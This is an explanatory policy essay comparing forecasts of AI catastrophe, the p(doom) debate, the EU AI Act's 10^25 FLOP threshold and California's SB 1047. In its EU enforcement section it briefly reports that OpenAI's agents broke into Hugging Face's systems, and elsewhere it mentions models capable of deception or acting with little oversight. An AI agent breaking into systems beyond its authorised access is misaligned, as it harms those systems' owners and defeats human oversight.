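An epidemic is only one kind of catastrophe AI could cause, and a legislator may want an estimate that covers all of them. AI researchers often give a personal guess, called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that such figures suddenly became a pressing question for lawmakers and investors that week. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

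Three recent exercises replaced personal guesses with a set procedure. Their headline figures for roughly the same five years still ranged from 0.3% to 21.5%, mostly because they covered very different events.

### How each group made its estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study in three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years.

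A harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm that the researchers considered comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The average probability of a catastrophe was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This category covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, hacking or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction.

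The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP defined a catastrophe almost as the tournament did, as the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 at 0.3%.

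The Forecasting Research Institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) asks AI models similar questions. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the launch forecasts came from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searched the web, read sources and gave a probability with a short explanation. AIRO reports the median of the four probabilities.

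| | Delphi study | LEAP, Wave 9 | AIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who answered | People who work on AI risk | Experts from several fields | Four AI models |
| What counted as a catastrophe | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | Death of over 10% of humanity | Death of at least 10% of humanity |
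| Causes covered | One kind of AI risk | Any AI-related cause | Any AI-related cause |
| Statistic | Mean | Median | Median |
| Chance by 2030 | 21.5% | 0.3% | 0.47% |

### Why the headline figures differ so much

An AI disaster that killed 100 million people would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in LEAP or AIRO, where the threshold is over 800 million deaths. Large enough financial losses would also count in the Delphi study, even if nobody died.

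Ordinary crime could come close to that financial threshold. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses would total about $105 billion over five years. An expert who added up five years of losses and attributed most of them to AI could call the result catastrophic, while one who pictured a single event would not. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because estimates of current damage already exceeded that figure.

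Press coverage sometimes left out these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that, within five years, AI had a one-in-five chance of acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing mass harm "that could kill millions". It did not mention that $100 billion in losses was enough to count.

The choice of average also affects the estimate. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The mean is 21.6% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, where a few high answers can raise the mean far above the median. The mean does at least reflect how worried the minority is, whereas the median in this example would still be 5% if the highest answer were 21% instead of 80%.

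Readers could also err in the other direction by combining the Delphi study's estimates as if the risks were independent. Its experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%. The researchers did not ask the experts for this combined probability and caution against inferring it, because catastrophes of different kinds probably share causes.

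### A closer comparison

LEAP asked about a smaller disaster as well, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. If it does happen, the median expert expected a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying gives a rough probability for each date:

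chance by 2031 = 62% × 25% ≈ 16%

chance by 2035 = 62% × 50% = 31%

The superforecasters gave a 70% chance of a serious AI accident or attack by 2050 and the same conditional forecasts, which together imply about 18% by 2031 and 35% by 2035. They therefore thought such an event fairly likely within ten years, although they put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at a fraction of one percent.

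These products are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. For example, if three forecasters gave 10%, 62% and 90% for an event by 2050, and 10%, 25% and 60% for its coming by 2031 if it happens at all, both medians would match LEAP's. But the median of their three products could be as low as 6% or as high as 22.5%, depending on which forecaster gave which answers. Calculating the actual median requires each forecaster's answers to both questions.

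Even so, 16% is much closer than 0.3% to the Delphi study's 21.5%. But LEAP's death threshold is 20,000 times lower and its question covers every kind of AI harm, which should make its figure higher than the Delphi study's. The Delphi question, though, includes intangible harm and possibly the total from many small incidents, which should raise the Delphi figure. The experts may also have disagreed.

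The thresholds equate one death with very different amounts of economic damage. LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion works out to $2 billion per death, and the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion works out to $100,000. One of AIRO's thresholds for smaller incidents, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, works out to $2.2 million. Nobody meant these ratios as the value of a life, but they affect which outcomes forecasters have in mind. One airliner brought down by an AI error could meet LEAP's threshold. The Delphi threshold is easier to reach through economic damage than through deaths, because a million deaths would almost certainly cost far more than $100 billion.

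Lawmakers have chosen definitions closer to LEAP's smaller event than to the death of 800 million people. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) interviews Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studied how a terrorist attack using AI might happen. His group counted incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because some laws on frontier models use similar thresholds. LEAP's forecasters would presumably have given a higher probability if $1 billion in damage had been enough to qualify.

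### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues recruited people with at least two years' work on AI risk or three substantial contributions to the field. Their 826 invitations brought in 163 participants, and the other 109 came through a public form or professional networks. Experts rated only the kinds of risk they knew about, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities comes from about 120 people who had chosen to specialise in it.

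People often study a danger because they think it is serious, and those who think it is exaggerated usually work on something else. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that their experts had no track record in forecasting. They chose specialists because a generalist might not be able to distinguish 24 technical risks. Asking specialists is a reasonable way to rank the risks, but a less reliable way to estimate how large each one is.

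LEAP recruited more widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single median does not show.

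Changing who is on a forecasting panel can change its estimate more than any event is likely to. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In a panel this divided, the median depends mainly on which side has more members.

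### Slow progress, fast progress and precautions

LEAP's experts also gave forecasts conditional on two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, with AIRO's figures for comparison.

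| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no assumption | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute describes the difference in risk between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than 12 times as high under rapid progress.

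A law passed now might last until 2036, which falls between the dates in the table. If the yearly risk is constant from 2030 to 2050, the cumulative risk by the end of 2036 is about 0.4% under slow progress, 0.8% with no assumption about progress and 2.2% under rapid progress. AIRO's forecasts also give 2.2%. These figures could easily be too low or too high, since the forecasters might have expected most of the danger to come early or late in that period.

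The weight a legislator gives the rapid scenario should depend on when she expects AGI. In a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed nine out of ten professionals in every job that is mainly not physical. For a legislator who expects such systems by 2030, the bottom LEAP row is the relevant one, even if she otherwise trusts the panel.

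She cannot easily learn from LEAP how likely its experts thought each scenario was. An early version of that question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched events. An expert certain of moderate progress might expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 30% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute revised its report after readers pointed out that these answers were not ordinary probabilities.

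A reader of *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the Delphi study, asked whether the experts had merely begun to associate AI with dangers that would exist anyway. The Delphi study cannot be used to answer this because it covered only harm from AI, but LEAP covered other causes too. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and from AI at 10%. In the slow scenario, experts attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7%. The risk from everything else is therefore about 5% in both scenarios. This calculation again combines medians, but it suggests that experts thought AI would add to other risks rather than replace them.

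The Delphi study comes closest to estimating what precautions could achieve. When its experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, their average estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. But the researchers deliberately left the measures unspecified. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law, so a legislator can't attribute the reduction to any particular bill.

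### Cybercrime losses up to 2031

LEAP's forecasts of cybercrime are easier to check, because the FBI publishes the losses that victims report each year.

| Median expert forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion in 2031 if AI progressed rapidly. Those who expected high losses argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders, for example by making it cheap to fake a relative's voice or write a personal message to each victim.

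Even the rapid forecast implies slower growth than the recent trend. Reported losses rose about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The slow forecast implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025 to 2031, and the rapid one about 22%. If reported losses kept growing at 27% a year, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031.

The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, since banks and telephone companies also adapt. The trend covers only three years, and the totals depend on how many victims report. But forecasts in the 2022 tournament were, on average, no more accurate than simple trends, so a finance ministry planning for fraud should ask why losses would grow more slowly even with much more capable AI. The results for 2026 will give the first indication of whether the panel was too optimistic.

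### A government order that did not count

LEAP also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute followed the resolution criteria in deciding that this did not resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. But a company that had read "25% by 2028" as the chance of serious government intervention would have been badly unprepared for the order.

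The opposite error occurs when an event fits the words of a question but not its purpose. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares forecasts on two public platforms, including a forecast of whether an AI disaster would kill a million people or cause $1 trillion in damage. A commenter asked whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, had already met the damage threshold when its sudden popularity wiped about $1 trillion off the value of technology shares. The question's wording did not explicitly exclude such a loss.

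Forecasters can reduce both problems by asking several closely related questions. LEAP could have asked separately about blocking a model's release, withdrawing a released model and limiting who may use a model. A legislator would see which kind of intervention the experts expected, and a surprise in one category would not make the whole forecast useless. Human panels have limited time, but an AI model can answer hundreds of such questions.

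### What AI forecasters add

AIRO produces weekly forecasts for many dates and levels of harm. Its models can also make forecasts under specific assumptions. At launch, each model forecast the best AI system's score in March 2027 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Under the assumption of a score at the top quarter of a model's expected range, its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

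There is good evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in early September two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines.

None of this shows that a model can estimate the chance of catastrophe in 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several abilities that researchers have yet to demonstrate. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The best human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One failure that Astral Codex Ten cites is their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of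 the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, within the year.

Researchers cannot simply tell the models to assume faster AI progress, because the models then tend to raise every estimate related to AI without working out what would follow. The institute is now using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, to test whether models understand cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a country's AI policy.

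AIRO's estimates are also less independent of human opinion than they appear, because the models learned from human writing, including much about AI risk, and can find LEAP's published forecasts when they search the web. The agreement between AIRO and LEAP on the order of magnitude for 2030 is therefore only weak evidence for either estimate. The four models' estimates for 2050 still ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

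At launch, AIRO put the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months at 0.01%. If that risk stayed constant, it would add up to about 0.04% by the end of 2030, but AIRO's forecast for that period was 0.47%. The models' forecasts evidently include a steep rise in the yearly risk, and nobody has tested how well the models can predict such a rise.

Weekly updates can also make small changes look more important than they are. The forecast for 2050 was 6% at launch, but less than two weeks later Harford gave it as under 5%. If both figures are correct, the change is more likely to reflect variation in the models' sources or reasoning than new information about the middle of the century. A government should look at changes over months before treating them as a warning.

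### Whether lawmakers should use such numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not rely on probabilities of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparable. They first made the case in 2024 and republished it in 2026, when p(doom) was attracting new attention from policymakers. They object only to these probabilities, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

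They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is induction, which uses the frequency of similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. No past events are similar to extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried comparisons with extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

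A deductive estimate starts from a reliable theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids partly this way, because asteroids follow known physical laws. No comparable theory describes how AI companies, governments and future machines will behave. That leaves subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating it as a number makes a guess look like the result of a tested method.

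Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, especially when the restriction harms some people more than others. If it banned the open release of AI models, for example, companies and researchers who rely on those models would lose a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a government could justify the ban to them by citing a probability it could not explain.

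Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people who give numbers about AI progress build up a record that others can check. This is a strong defence of forecasting benchmark scores or cybercrime losses. It is a much weaker defence of forecasting extinction, because nobody will be able to score that forecast if it comes true, and among participants in the 2022 tournament, a good record on short-run questions did not predict beliefs about long-run risk.

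Aryeh Englander made another reply in a comment on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, as the blog was formerly called. He accepted that the forecasts were unreliable, but argued that, for the same reason, no one can say confidently that restrictions are unnecessary. A parliament that rejects a safety law because the risk is "speculative" is also judging the risk, even if it never states a number.

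*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a precise estimate is unnecessary, because even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that 1% is another guess, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody has good grounds to put the chance far below 1%. That claim is plausible, and it supports spending on research more readily than an expensive ban, because the case for a ban depends much more on whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%.

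Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these probabilities cannot support a cost-benefit calculation. LEAP's slow scenario implies at least 660,000 expected deaths from an AI catastrophe by 2030, and its rapid scenario at least 8 million. An official could justify very different budgets depending on which estimate they chose, and no past catastrophe could show which was more accurate.

Their objection is much weaker for smaller events. Forecasters can start from past cyberattacks, infrastructure failures and transport accidents when they estimate the chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths. Comparisons between scenarios are also somewhat more reliable than the absolute figures, because a panel that is generally too pessimistic will probably exaggerate the risk in both scenarios. But these comparisons do not prove cause and effect. For instance, rapid AI progress might coincide with weaker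 regulation, in which case slowing progress alone would lower the risk by less than the forecasts suggest.

Officials who do quote such a number should explain where it came from. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) compares an AI researcher to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust. The client would be angry to learn later that the adviser had guessed, even sincerely. "Half of the experts on this panel put the risk below 0.3%" is harder to misunderstand than "the risk is 0.3%".

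Harford suggests that the ritual exchange of such numbers may distract people from deciding what to do about the danger. He retells a story about a mainframe maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether customers would get that power from mainframes or small machines. An accurate forecast of total demand would not have saved its business. Similarly, a legislator who knew that LEAP's 62% was right would still have to decide what to protect. The panel's expectations about how the event would happen are more useful for that decision. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure, followed by harm from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They less often expected transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

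## The EU AI Act and models that came after its first draft

Legislators usually have to act before forecasters agree. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted the Act in 2024 with a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which the draft had hardly considered.

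### Rules sorted by use

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) called AI "a fast evolving family of technologies". It regulated what people used AI for, which avoided the need to predict how the technology would evolve. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk uses, such as choosing between job applicants, would have to meet requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Companies would have to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, but most other uses would carry no new duties.

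This is a sensible way to write a law that has to last. A program that unfairly rejects older applicants does the same harm whatever technique it uses, so a rule about hiring can stay the same when the technique changes.

The draft judged a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had specified. This approach works only if somebody can say what a system is for, but a general-purpose model can write poems, rank job applicants and advise on loans. A small firm that built a hiring tool on another company's model would have to meet the high-risk requirements, although it could neither inspect the training data nor correct the model. The draft also did not clearly cover a model that could help a hacker, because no provider would list hacking as an intended purpose.

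The Council agreed its position in December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release. It wanted to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details later. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models, including a duty to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules for all general-purpose models but put the heaviest duties only on the most capable ones.

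### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A provider whose model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, has further duties. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* lists them as assessing the risks, testing the model for dangerous abilities, protecting it from theft and tampering, and reporting serious incidents.

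The Act identifies these models using a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a legal duty applies. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

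Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and adds that a model's full abilities may be better understood after its release. Compute is a rough measure, but a developer knows how much it plans to use before it has a finished model to test. The threshold also excluded most small firms and universities at first. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run that reached the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

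The number of models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has grown quickly. By June 2025 Epoch AI believed it had identified more than 30. One was Meta's Llama 3 405B, which anyone can download. Digital Magazin reports that Austria's regulator estimated the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How the threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP today to reach some dangerous capability, and the requirement falls by a factor of r every year. After t years:

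compute needed = 10^25 / r^t

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Threefold | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Fivefold | 3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 × 10^18 FLOP |

Threefold a year is one of several estimates. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell by half about every eight months, or nearly threefold a year, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. As with METR's trend, modest differences in the rate compound over ten years, so the twofold and fivefold rows end up almost 10,000 times apart.

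Even the twofold rate would undermine a fixed threshold within a decade. At the threefold rate, a developer could repeat a €50 million training run for about €200,000 after five years and less than €1,000 after ten, even if the price of computation stayed the same. A capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would take less than 10^23 after a little over four years. The Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as the rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so the developer might then escape even the basic duties.

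Whether this is a failure depends on what makes a model dangerous. *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A frontier model from 2024 would not meet that definition in 2034. The Commission suggests that society may adapt to more advanced models over time. Such adaptation is plausible for a type of fraud that banks have learned to detect, but the release of a better model does not make an older model's advice on making a dangerous virus any less useful to an attacker.

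Rising budgets create the opposite problem, because as the leading developers use more computation each year, a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. The Commission could instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that a run of 10^27 FLOP would move it to 10^26. The number of regulated models would probably grow more slowly, but dangerous older models would drop out of regulation, and developers could not be sure in advance whether their models would be covered. No fixed threshold can solve both problems, since more efficient training is a reason to lower it and bigger budgets are a reason to raise it.

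The threshold also leaves out computation spent when people use a model. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation that developers use to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data. But after release, a model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes more attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. A well-funded attacker could therefore do more damage with a model below the threshold than a casual user could with one above it.

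### Four ways to keep the Act current

The Act's drafters expected the threshold to become outdated, so *Article 51* requires the Commission to change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which it writes and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force. At the threefold rate, reaching the same capability would by then have taken only about 10^24 FLOP.

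The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold. It may consider how many people and businesses use the model, how independently it can act and which tools it has access to. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. This deals with efficient training better than a new threshold would, because officials would examine the model itself. However, they first have to notice it, and a small developer's model might attract little attention until someone misuses it. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would let outsiders check how much the Commission relies on compute.

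Much of the technical detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which experts can revise without amending the Act. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission adopted its guidelines on 18 July 2025, shortly after the code appeared and two weeks before the duties began. This timing gave providers little time to prepare, but it let the drafters take account of models that did not exist when the Act passed. The code is more flexible than the Act but has weaker legal force, since a provider may ignore it and show compliance in another way.

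Scheduled reviews are slower. As adopted, Article 112 requires the Commission to check every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need to change. The Commission must evaluate its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, by August 2028, and the whole Act by August 2029. By then, at the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a fixed capability would have fallen by a factor of 243 since the Act came into force. The Commission can change the threshold sooner, but it cannot replace compute with a different approach unless the Parliament and the Council amend the Act.

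EU lawmakers have already amended the AI Act once. In July 2026 they adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. Among other changes, it banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The EU can therefore respond fairly quickly to a harm that people can already see, at least when its governments agree. Governments are less likely to agree about an expected harm that has no victims yet.

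### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

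In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The 2021 draft would have given the Commission little basis for such questions, because nobody had sold those agents for a high-risk use. The new chapter includes a duty to report serious incidents of any kind, so the legislators who added it did not need to predict this kind of break-in.

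Enforcement still depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify their compute use and test results. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can check some claims about a few models, but would struggle to examine every new version of more than 30 models.

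### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 draft, are further behind schedule than the chapter on general-purpose models. The Omnibus moved the start date for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

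The Omnibus's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. A bank might know that its credit-scoring system had to be accurate, but not what tests would prove it. If the rules had started on time, the bank could have spent heavily on the wrong tests and had to pay again when the standards arrived. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to the headline of Clancy (2026), *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

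This is a good argument that the start date was premature, but it does not show that the rules were. The lawmakers did not claim that hiring or credit systems had turned out safer than expected. They had overestimated how quickly standards bodies and governments would work, which would have caused the same trouble even if they had been entirely right about the technology.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the high-risk rules demand too much and that the Omnibus only delayed them. If she is right, companies will face the same excessive burden in December 2027. But the Omnibus did make some lasting cuts. It moved most of the requirements for machinery into a separate law and narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features meant only for convenience or efficiency.

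One can argue against the delay without forecasting future AI, because employers and lenders already use these systems, and people can be denied a job or a loan today because a system is biased. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that bans on practices such as emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply too. But a rejected applicant often cannot tell that software treated her unfairly, which is why the Act requires providers to look for bias before they sell the system.

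The delay will also have effects after 2027. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities.) The extra sixteen months give companies time to put more such systems on the market and a reason to put off major redesigns, even ones that would make the systems fairer. Frequent updates may limit this problem, since many AI products change too much to keep the exemption for long.

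Lawmakers could have answered much of the criticism by delaying only the duties that depend on standards, such as measuring accuracy or bias. Companies hardly need standards to keep records or to tell workers that a high-risk system is assessing them, so those simpler duties could have started on time.

The Commission had proposed that the delayed duties should begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and slow work on standards cannot postpone it automatically, but the rules may again start before everyone is ready. From December 2027, for instance, some organisations must assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights before they use it. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft form for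 that assessment until 15 January 2027, which leaves less than 11 months to finish the form and for those organisations to learn to use it.

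## California's frontier AI bills and the case for acting early

The EU wrote its rules for general-purpose models after people had used ChatGPT and seen what such models could do. In California, where many of the leading developers are based, legislators tried to regulate models more dangerous than any that then existed. This is anticipatory regulation, meaning rules for capabilities or harms that people expect but have not yet seen.

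State senator Scott Wiener introduced *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) in February 2024. The California Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed a weaker successor, SB 53, in September 2025.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Mass casualties or damage on that scale also counted if a model caused them by acting with little human oversight and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person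 could find elsewhere.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a protocol for testing whether it was dangerous. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could have cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model.

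The legislators warned that "future development" might help people create new threats, but they did not claim that existing models could do such damage. Supporters argued that the rules had to be in place before anyone built a dangerous model. A developer can change its plans fairly easily before training, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Wiener presented the bill as modest, calling it a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model if its developer cannot keep the risks below set thresholds. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation. Companies could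 reasonably oppose a law that repeated their own promises, because the attorney general could have sued them for breaking the law, whereas they can reinterpret a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of their risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the bill could miss dangerous models, and it would miss more of them each year as training became more efficient. But legislators could have added another way to identify these models, as the EU did when it let the Commission designate them individually.

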